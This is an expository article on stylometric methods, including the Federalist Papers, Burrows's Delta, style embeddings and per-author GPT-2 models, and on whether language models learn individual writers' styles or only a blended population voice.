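# Do language models capture individual authors or only a blended population voice?

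## How an author's style is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from text by millions of people. It is an open question whether it learns their styles separately and could imitate any of them, or retains only an average style that belongs to no real author. The answer affects whether a model is better described as a simulator of many distinct people or as a single blended character.

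Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, offers a way to test whether a language model has captured an individual author. For more than sixty years, its practitioners have identified the writers of unsigned texts from small habits, such as how often a person writes "upon". If a model has learned how a person writes, the same methods should attribute its imitation to that person. If they don't, the model may never have learned the style, or it may be able to produce the style but not do so when a user asks. How an experimenter elicits text from the model therefore matters as much as the tool that measures it.

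### How a language model produces text

Language models write by next-word prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

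P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the model assigns real text as high a probability as possible. The formula has no term for the author, so a model learns about individual writers only because doing so helps it predict their next word.

A model with only this training is called a base model, or pretrained model. It continues whatever text it is given, so after the opening of a letter, it writes more of the letter. Developers then apply post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences between answers, or tasks that a program can grade. This produces a chat model, the kind the public uses as an assistant. Because post-training rewards certain ways of answering, a chat model's prose may not show everything its base model learned.

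The two common ways to make a language model imitate a particular writer are in-context prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, a user puts instructions or samples of the person's writing into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the author's texts, which changes its internal numbers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose prompting for their experiments because a fraudster would probably use it, since it is cheap and takes little skill.

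### The Federalist Papers

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several people wrote a text or, in its hardest form, naming the writer without a list of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether one particular person wrote it. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* that one can break any attribution problem into a series of verifications.

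The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disputed whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of the essays. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute by counting words, and they published the full study as a book in 1964.

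Hamilton and Madison are hard to tell apart except by their use of function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that any text needs whatever its subject. The best single word is "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000 words. Sentence length does not separate them, since Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words with a strong meaning, such as "war", do not help much either, because their rate depends on whether an essay is about armies or about voting.

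Suppose a passage of 1,000 words contains "upon" three times. To weigh that evidence one needs the probability of such a count for each man. If a word turns up rarely and at a steady average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly x uses:

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λˣ ÷ x!

For Hamilton λ is 3, and the probability of three uses is e^(−3) × 27 ÷ 6, or 0.224. For Madison λ is 1/6, and the same sum gives 0.00065. Dividing Hamilton's probability by Madison's gives the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, relative to how probable it is if the rival is true. The factorials cancel, which leaves one line of arithmetic:

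(3 ÷ 1/6)³ × e^(−(3 − 1/6)) = 18³ × e^(−2.833) = 5,832 × 0.0588 ≈ 343

Three uses of "upon" in 1,000 words therefore favour Hamilton by about 343 to 1. This figure is sensitive to small changes in the rates. Rounding Madison's rate up to 0.2 lowers it to 15³ × e^(−2.8), or about 205 to 1. The word's absence is weaker evidence, with 1,000 words without "upon" favouring Madison by about 17 to 1.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A reader with no prior opinion would end at 343 to 1 for Hamilton, while a historian who began at 1,000 to 1 for Madison would still favor Madison by about 3 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace therefore combined 30 words, whose likelihood ratios can be multiplied together if the words occur independently. The results favored Madison for all 12 disputed papers, by more than 200 to 1 even in the weakest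 case, No. 55. A group of eight very common words, including "to", "by" and "of", contributed more to these results than "upon" did.

Odds of this kind are easy to inflate because words do not occur independently. In *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a reissue of the book, Nerbonne (2007) credits Mosteller and Wallace with measuring this problem and correcting for it, which many of their successors did not do. Writers also use words at different rates from one piece to the next, so real counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. For one Hamilton essay, Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson gave odds about 22,000 times as high as the negative binomial, which has a thicker tail. Their figure for No. 55 comes from the negative binomial.

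### Distances over frequent words

The Federalist method requires a probability model for each candidate's words. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed something simpler, a distance between texts known as Burrows's Delta, and it became the standard measure in literary attribution. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, lay out the steps. Take the most frequent words in a collection of texts, often a few hundred. For each text A, work out the share fᵢ(A) that each word i has of the whole. Then standardize that share, using the word's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ across the collection:

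zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text overuses or underuses a word. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts over all n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Standardizing gives rarer words more influence on Delta, as an invented example shows. If "the" has a standard deviation of 6 uses per 1,000 words across a collection and "upon" has one of 0.5, then two texts that differ by 3 uses of "the" and 1 use of "upon" per 1,000 words are half a standard deviation apart on "the" and two apart on "upon". Delta is the average of the two, 1.25, and most of it comes from "upon", the rarer word. Evert and colleagues found that without standardizing, words beyond the hundredth in frequency hardly affect the result. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev,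 2026) describes the same effect as a weighting in which a given difference in a word's rate counts more when that rate varies less across the collection.

Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, applied Delta to a novel that a few writers have credited to Percy Shelley, Mary's husband. On the 200 most frequent words, *Frankenstein* has a Delta distance of 0.642 from Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 from those of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 from Percy Shelley's. When they removed each text in turn and treated it as anonymous, Delta attributed all but one to the right author.

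Their study also suggests that an author's measurable style can hold across different narrators but change with genre. *Frankenstein* has three narrators, yet each narrator's part is closer in style to the whole novel than any other book is. Percy Shelley's poems and essays differ so much in style from his novels that Suddaby and Ross left out the essays and treated the poems as a different author's work.

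A variant called Cosine Delta treats each list of z-scores as a vector and compares only the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. The result depends on which words a writer favours and avoids, but not on how strong those preferences are overall. Evert and colleagues tested the measures on novels in English, French and German, using 75 books by 25 authors in each language, and had a program sort the books into 25 groups. Cosine Delta grouped the books more accurately than Burrows's original measure in all three languages. Over a wide range of settings, its groupings scored above 90% on a scale of agreement with the true authors where 0 is chance.

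A perfectly averaged voice would use every word at the collection's mean rate, so all its z-scores would be zero. Its Delta from any author would equal the size of that author's own departures from the mean, which is fairly small for anyone who writes in an ordinary way. Cosine Delta would be undefined, because a vector of zeros has no direction. A small Delta between an imitation and an unremarkable writer may therefore reflect the imitation's blandness, so an experimenter needs to check that the imitation is closer to its target than to other writers.

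### N-grams and grammar models

Other methods use short sequences. A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters. For example, the 3-grams in "the quick" include "the", "he " and "e q". Character n-grams capture word endings, punctuation and pairs of small words, and they far outnumber common words. They also capture subject matter. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if that" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". Two texts about grief therapy will share such sequences whoever wrote them.

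A grammar model avoids this by hiding the content. A program replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a label for their word class and leaves function words and punctuation in place. Nini and colleagues train a very small language model on what remains of a person's writing, so that it predicts the next item from the few before it. They then compute how probable a disputed text is under the candidate's grammar model and divide by how probable it is under models of other people's grammar. The result, called LambdaG, is a likelihood ratio like the one for "upon", but based on sequences instead of counts. It outperformed seven other verification methods overall in tests on 12 datasets. This is encouraging for the question of what language models learn, because it shows that next-word prediction on one person's text, with the subject matter removed, retains enough to tell that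 person from others.

### Style embeddings

The newest family of methods uses a neural network to choose the features. The network converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. General-purpose embeddings mostly reflect meaning and distinguish writers poorly. Jeong and Rockova tested several on the *Federalist Papers*, including some from GPT and LLaMA models. A small statistical model of function words completely separated the known Hamilton essays from the known Madison essays and again attributed the disputed ones to Madison. With the GPT embeddings, the two men's essays overlapped.

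A style embedding comes from a network trained for the purpose. The best known is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its training is contrastive: the network receives posts by a very large number of users of the forum site Reddit, and each adjustment moves texts by the same person closer together and texts by different people further apart. Afterwards it can place writers it never met in training. The usual measure of closeness is cosine distance. For two embeddings x and y it is:

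d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries of x and y, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

LUAR works much better with more text. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR's AUC on blog posts was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 when it pooled five posts per author. AUC is the chance that a random pair of texts by one author scores as more alike than a random pair by two different authors, so guessing gives 0.5.

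The drawback is that nobody can say exactly what the numbers encode. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that training on a varied enough set of authors is meant to make the network rely on what stays constant in a person's writing, mainly style, and disregard what changes, such as topic. The paper also acknowledges that separating style from topic completely may not be possible. According to *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024), LUAR draws on people's topical preferences as well as their style.

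### Setting a threshold and controlling for topic

To use the distance between two texts to judge whether they have the same author, researchers need a threshold, which they set by measuring pairs of human texts whose authorship is certain. Gupta and Ishihara drew two reviews by each of 2,144 Amazon reviewers as same-author pairs, then drew an equal number of pairs by different reviewers. They computed the cosine distance within every pair and found the threshold that best separated the two sets. They repeated this ten times and averaged the thresholds. A threshold holds only for a given embedding and kind of text; across the six embeddings they compared, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. An imitation succeeds if its distance from the target's real writing falls below the threshold.

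Even with the best embedding, some pairs of texts by the same person fail to match, and some pairs by different people match. The success rate of a model's imitations means little unless it is compared with both of these human rates.

The impostors method replaces the fixed distance with repeated comparisons. Suddaby and Ross ran 100 rounds of them on *Frankenstein*. In each round, a program randomly picked half of the features and half of the texts by other authors, the impostors, and recorded whether the novel was closer to a work by the candidate than to any of those impostors. Mary Shelley's work was closer in every round, Godwin's in at most 7%, and Percy Shelley's in none. With word counts as features, a result between 20% and 78% would have been inconclusive. Forensic researchers often convert the score into a likelihood ratio, so that a court learns how strong the evidence is instead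 of getting only a yes or no.

The comparison texts have to be of the same kind as the disputed one. Nini and colleagues cite an experiment in which the impostors method verified the authorship of chat logs with an accuracy of 0.92 when the impostor texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 0.74 with blogs as impostors, and to 0.54, little better than chance, with business emails or academic articles.

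Researchers also have to control for topic. In Gupta and Ishihara's collection, no reviewer covers the same product category twice, so two reviews by one person cannot match merely because both are about headphones. With n-gram methods, researchers can mask the content words. Zeng and Nini (2026) note in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that masking suits neural embeddings less well, because masked text differs from the text those networks learned from. Topic is a greater problem with imitations, since a model that has just read someone's posts about gardening, and then writes about gardening, will seem closer to that person on any measure that is sensitive to topic.

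### Verification systems, detectors and readers

An imitation can be tested by a verification system, a machine-text detector or human readers. A detector estimates whether a program or a human wrote the text, regardless of whose style it is meant to imitate. Human readers go by their impression, which may rest on a few conspicuous habits. Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. A letter by someone other than the target author should pass a perfect detector, since a human wrote it, but fail verification. A generated letter could closely match the target author's use of function words and still contain stock phrases that mark it as machine-made.

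Close analysis can detect an imitation that fools readers, as a murder case recounted by Zeng and Nini shows. In 2012, Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and then wrote to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he put them in his emails. The emails deceived some recipients, but forensic linguists saw that his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers.

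Readers and verification tests have similarly differed on imitations by language models. Zeng and Nini cite earlier studies in which readers often failed to detect a model's imitation of an author. But when Zeng and Nini prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to imitate authors, most of the imitations failed authorship verification.

Verification and detection can also overlap. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) reports that style features learned from human authors also help to separate machine text from human text. Zeng and Nini found that LUAR rejected imitations more reliably than it rejected genuine texts by other people, and they suspect it was partly reacting to general signs of machine writing, such as an unusually varied vocabulary. When an embedding of this type rejects an imitation, the language model may have missed the person's style, or it may have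 come close but left traces that no human writer would.

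## What a model trained on many authors should learn

The arithmetic that separates Hamilton from Madison also describes what an ideal language model would do with their writing. Suppose that every document in the training text has one author. The probability of a document is then a sum over everyone who might have written it:

P(text) = Σₐ P(a) × P(text | a)

P(a) is author a's share of the documents, and P(text | a) is the probability that a would write this one. To predict the next word w, a model needs its probability given the context c, which is the text so far. That is the probability of c followed by w, divided by the probability of c alone. Each of these is a sum over authors:

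P(w | c) = Σₐ P(a) × P(c | a) × P(w | a, c) ÷ Σₐ P(a) × P(c | a)

By Bayes' theorem, P(a) × P(c | a) divided by the lower sum is P(a | c), the probability that a is the author given the text so far. This leaves:

P(w | c) = Σₐ P(a | c) × P(w | a, c)

The best prediction is therefore an average of all the authors' predictions, with weights that change with every word. Training pushes a model toward this formula because no other prediction has a lower expected error on such text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe base models with the same equation in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) gives the same rule for a model that learns from artificial languages, with a new language for each training sequence. Under that rule, the model weights each language by how well it explains the text so far.

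Take a training set to which Hamilton and Madison contributed equally, and consider only the word "upon". Before the first word each man has a weight of one half, so the predicted rate is:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1/6 ≈ 1.6 uses per 1,000 words

Neither man writes like that. Now suppose the first 1,000 words contain "upon" three times, which favors Hamilton by 343 to 1. His weight rises to 343/344, or 0.997, and the predicted rate becomes:

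0.997 × 3 + 0.003 × 1/6 ≈ 2.99 uses per 1,000 words

If the passage had contained no "upon", the odds would favor Madison by 17 to 1 and the predicted rate would be 0.32, still about twice his own. A single "upon" would leave the odds almost even and the predicted rate close to its starting value. A real model would also use the other words, so its predictions would usually settle on one author sooner. Still, the same model can predict like an average of many authors at the first word and like one author a few pages later, so the length of the context matters in any test.

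### Sampling and choosing the likeliest word

Suppose a program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. These probabilities multiply to P(text), so the finished texts have the same distribution as texts produced by drawing an author at random and having that author write. Each text belongs to one author, although the program never chooses one. The first words fit some authors better than others, so the weights on those authors increase, and later words tend to fit them too.

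With the two-author training set, about half of the long samples would use "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words, and the other half about once per 6,000 words. The average over all the samples would be 1.6 per 1,000, but few samples would come near that rate. A researcher who pools a model's outputs before measuring them could therefore find an averaged voice that appears in none of the individual texts.

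Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrates the effect with an invented encyclopedia that has three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of the articles it generated fitted that kind. This task is much easier than telling millions of people apart, because there were only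 three kinds of author and they differed in what they stated, not in small habits.

Even if a model has learned every author perfectly, a program that always picks the model's likeliest word can produce text that resembles none of them. For example, a model might have learned three equally likely writers, each with one habit that the others lack. The first writes "whilst" for "while", the second "upon" for "on", and the third "towards" for "toward", each 60% of the time. When the text first needs "while" or "whilst", the probability of "whilst" is a third of 60%, or 20%, so the program writes "while". This makes the first writer less likely, but the probability of "upon" at the next choice is still only 25%, and the probability of "towards" at the third is 33%. After that the three writers are equally likely again, so if the choices keep coming in this order, the text never shows any of the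 habits. A real text by one of these writers would avoid that writer's habit ten times in a row only about once in 10,000 cases.

Most programs control this with a setting called temperature. At 1 they sample from the model's unaltered probabilities, and near 0 they almost always take the most likely option. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the effect in chess, using models trained only to predict the next move in human games. They prove that plain sampling from an average of players cannot beat the best of those players, while a low temperature acts as a majority vote that can cancel out individual errors. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500 when the temperature was 0.001. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which fits the paper's finding that the vote helps only when the data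 are diverse enough. The proof gives every player the same weight at every move, so it leaves out the inference about who is playing. The example of the three writers shows that even when a model makes that inference, the vote can still remove a writer's peculiarities. Removing peculiarities is an advantage in chess, but an imitation needs them.

### When a model falls back on a type of writer

The weights settle on one author only if the context contains enough evidence. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that the evidence for the wrong components of a mixture, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. It shrinks faster when the components differ more. Hamilton and Madison are easy to tell apart because they use "upon" at such different rates. If Hamilton's rival used it twice per 1,000 words, three uses in 1,000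 words would favor Hamilton by only 1.24 to 1, and reaching 343 to 1 on that word alone would take about 27,000 words. More candidates also increase the evidence needed. If Hamilton were one of a million equally likely authors, and all the others used "upon" as rarely as Madison, the same 1,000-word passage would raise his weight only to about 1 in 2,900.

A prompt made of someone's collected writing samples is also unlike most training documents. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that, in a simplified setting, a model that fits its training data exactly can still infer what the examples in a prompt have in common despite such a mismatch, if each example carries more information about the shared feature than the unusual format takes away. A short email in an ordinary style may not meet that condition.

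A longer context does not help a model imitate someone whose writing it never learned, unless it has learned how writing styles vary in general. A private individual may have left only a few posts in the training data, and a model of limited size reduces its error more by learning habits that thousands of people share. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds both specific and general learning in small models trained on a mixture of tasks. Some of the predictors they learn cover only the training tasks, while others cover the whole range from which those tasks came. By analogy, one language model might recognize only the authors it has read, and another might adapt to a new writer from a sample in its context. The analogy is only suggestive for prose, because the tasks were drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification.

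A model might also learn types of writer, which are broader than an individual author but narrower than a single blended voice. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that sources with similar beliefs and styles form clusters, and that a model infers the cluster from the context. After they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to one set of questions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. They also trained small models on arithmetic by invented agents, some reliable and some not. A model could extend an agent's reliability to operations it had never seen that agent perform, but only if the training data contained a group of agents who were reliable in general. It used what was true of similar agents to fill gaps in its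 information about one agent.

A model that did this with writing style would write like a typical retired engineer or teenage gamer when it lacked the evidence to write like a particular one. The result would be closer to the target's writing than to a random stranger's, so it could look like a successful imitation of the individual. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to compare the imitation with writing by other people of the same type.

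### Simulators, roles and personas

The pseudonymous researcher janus gave the mixture idea its best-known form in the essay *Simulators* (2022). The essay distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the people and characters in the text it generates). It compares the model to the laws of physics. A student's failed exam doesn't show a flaw in the laws of physics, and a clumsy paragraph from a model likewise reflects the writer that the prompt implied. Because the model has learned general rules for how text continues, janus expects it to simulate people who never appeared in the training data. The essay concedes that a prompt usually leaves much about the source of a text undetermined.

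This view is hard to refute because its defenders can blame any failed imitation on a poor prompt. A failure counts against the view only if it persists across several ways of eliciting the style, including long contexts and fine-tuning.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopt this idea and explain it with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has usually picked nothing, and gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. At any moment, a range of characters is consistent with the conversation, and that range narrows as the conversation continues. The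 weights P(a | c) describe this range. It follows that the base model has no "true authentic voice" beneath its roles. An authorship test could check this by running one short prompt many times and comparing the outputs, which should look like the work of different people. But many of the roles Shanahan and colleagues describe are stock figures from fiction, such as the rejected lover, and a model could play many of these without being able to imitate any particular person.

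Andreas makes a more limited claim, that models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that these representations affect the text the models write. The main example is a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, and setting that unit by hand made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. This is good evidence that a model can infer something about the writer. But millions of reviewers share a favorable opinion, so the example is better evidence that models infer types of authors than that they infer individual ones.

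The most recent position, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), concerns chat models and comes from researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In terms of the formula, post-training puts most of the weight on a single author regardless of the context. Part of the evidence comes from research on models' internal workings. One study found a direction in chat models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It found the same direction in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. If the proposal is right, a chat model's default voice is weak evidence of how many styles the model has learned, and a suitable prompt or further training should still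 bring out the others.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that personas explain everything. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct, which hardly any human writer would do. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the underlying model's limits, which distort the character it is simulating. These distortions could also leave a common trace in a model's imitations of different people, and LUAR may be partly detecting that trace.

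Other researchers doubt that a language model's text has any author behind it. Andreas, who disagrees, cites examples from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, of generated text that describes something impossible or contradicts itself. Andreas adds an example in which a narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also recalls that she always made it for them as a child. No one with coherent beliefs would write that. But text without a coherent author need not have an averaged style. A program with no intentions could still use "upon" at Hamilton's rate, so stylometry cannot show whether a text has an author behind it.

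The claim that a model has only an averaged voice is easier to test. In its strict form, it means that the weights never move, so the model still predicts 1.6 uses of "upon" after a page of Hamilton. Joshi and colleagues use "the classic view" for a related assumption about content, that a model tends to give the most frequent statement in its data. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) offers evidence against the strict form. It had models write social-media posts and comments as assigned characters, and a classifier then picked which of 43 characters had produced each text. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. The texts therefore do not come from one unvarying voice, but the classifier may have relied more on what the characters talked about than on how they wrote.

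The table lists the results to expect from authorship tests under each view. These are inferences, since most of the works address other questions.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct writers (*Simulators*; Shanahan and colleagues) | With enough context, a base model's continuation passes verification as the target's work | Adding more of the person's text never brings the continuation closer |
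| Types of writer (Joshi and colleagues) | The imitation is close to the target and equally close to similar people | Verification separates the imitation from similar people's texts |
| One selected persona (Marks and colleagues) | A chat model's imitations of different people resemble one another more than its base model's do | Base and chat models imitate equally varied styles |
| Averaged voice | Imitations come close to ordinary writers and never to distinctive ones | Imitations of distinctive writers pass verification |

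### Style and person

A model could pass such a test without capturing the person, for example by reproducing Hamilton's function words in an essay against the Constitution. Writing can also fail such a test and still convince readers, as when some took Jamie Starbuck's emails for his wife's despite the semicolons.

Research on "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular real person would, examines more than writing style. In the largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article.

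Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's and the human's answers, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped somewhat with ranking people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, where 1 would be a perfect match.

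Peng and colleagues give an example of how ranking can improve while accuracy does not. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics answers 3 for both and is off by one point each time. The twins answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

The errors are what we would expect if the model fell back on types. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers differed by 0.25 of the scale from their own humans' answers, by 0.18 from those of the model given no personal information, and by 0.13 from those of the model given only demographics. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead did not improve the results overall. Nearly all of the models were chat models, so post-training may have caused part of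 the reduced variation.

These twins learned from questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used people's own writing, which makes it more relevant to style. The study gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. As a control, the same models filled it in without any posts. With the posts, GPT-4's average error on openness, one of the five traits, fell from 0.58 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, while the error of Gemma, a small open model, rose from 0.47 to 0.49. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open, so its low average came mostly from people who scored high. The models are all old, and most users had written only a few hundred words.

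Other twins have done better. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best results were an accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation of 0.59, and both measures improved as the models received more of a person's earlier answers. The test questions came from the same survey as those answers, which probably made them easier to predict than Peng and colleagues' new studies. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) used another household survey and found that personas did best on common response patterns and worst on rare or subjective answers, where a person is least like others of the same type.

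## Models trained on one author each

A digital twin has to reproduce one person using a chat model that has learned from many other sources. A simpler approach is to train a network only on one author's books. If even that network learned nothing distinctive about its author, there would be little reason to expect a general model to do so.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, ran this test on eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. They trained a separate model from scratch for each author, using only that author's writing. The models used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but were much smaller. ContextLab, which published the trained models, lists the Baum model at about 8.1 million parameters (internal numbers).

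### Cross-entropy as evidence of authorship

Stropkay and colleagues judged each model by how well it predicted books outside its training data. Their measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The loss would be 0 if the model had given every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. In this invented example, two models read the words "he sat upon it" and differ only in how probable they make "upon":

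| Word | Probability in model A | −ln | Probability in model B | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| upon | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| it | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.30 | | 2.88 |

Model A has the lower loss, by 0.576 per word. Multiplying that gap by the four words gives 2.303, and e^2.303 is 10. The text is therefore ten times as probable under model A as under model B. In general:

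likelihood ratio = e^(n × (L_B − L_A))

If model A is trained on one author and model B on another, a lower loss on a text under A is evidence that the first author wrote it. Mosteller and Wallace drew the same kind of evidence from counts of "upon". Small differences add up across tokens, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token over 1,024 tokens gives odds of about 28,000 to 1.

Each probability takes the earlier words into account, so the calculation doesn't assume that words occur independently. But it relies on each model describing its author accurately, which no small network trained on a few books can do. The losses are therefore more reliable for ranking candidates than for stating odds. The models also have to be compared on the same text, because some books are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them.

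### Eight authors, eight models

For each author, Stropkay and colleagues set one book aside at random and drew 643,041 tokens from the others, so that every model had the same amount of training text. They trained each model until its loss on that text fell to 3.0, which is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. A model that treated all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of 10.8. They repeated the procedure ten times with new random choices.

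In every run, each author's held-out book had its lowest loss under that author's own model, so assigning each book to the model that predicted it best was right 100% of the time, compared with one time in eight for guessing. For seven authors, the gap between a model's losses on its own author and on the others was statistically significant (p < 0.001) after one or two epochs (an epoch is roughly one pass through the training text), but for Twain this took 77 epochs. This may be because Twain's six books include a novel narrated in dialect, another set in Tudor England and two travel books, so a held-out book could differ a lot from the rest. Stropkay and colleagues do not test this explanation.

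Some of the success may come from subject matter. The collection lists the two volumes of Melville's *Mardi* as separate books, so a model tested on one volume could have trained on the other. *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* share characters. Baum and Thompson are a better test because all their books in the collection are about the land of Oz and share many names. The models still distinguished the two authors.

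### Which words carry the style

To find out what the models were using, Stropkay and colleagues retrained them on three altered versions of the books. The first replaced every function word with a placeholder, the second replaced every content word with a placeholder, and the third replaced every word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "preposition". The table gives the t-statistic for each author, which is higher when a model's loss on its own author differs more reliably from its loss on the others. Values in parentheses were not significant at p < 0.001.

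| Author | Full text | Content words | Function words | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 50.64 | 25.46 | (−0.46) | 5.72 |
| Baum | 48.39 | 20.58 | 8.97 | (0.04) |
| Dickens | 16.37 | 8.04 | (3.69) | 4.41 |
| Fitzgerald | 25.94 | 11.21 | 11.52 | (0.43) |
| Melville | 23.38 | (1.28) | (2.08) | (0.81) |
| Thompson | 22.35 | (3.29) | 10.20 | (1.05) |
| Twain | 16.74 | 8.73 | 6.31 | (2.43) |
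| Wells | 35.73 | 15.79 | 4.49 | 4.05 |

Content words alone were enough to distinguish six authors, function words five, and parts of speech three. The difference between content words and function words was not significant overall. Austen's function words did not distinguish her. Thompson's distinguished her better than her content words did, perhaps because she set her stories in the world Baum created. Melville's model failed on all three altered versions of the text but succeeded on the full text, so what distinguishes him seems to be how he combines content words and function words.

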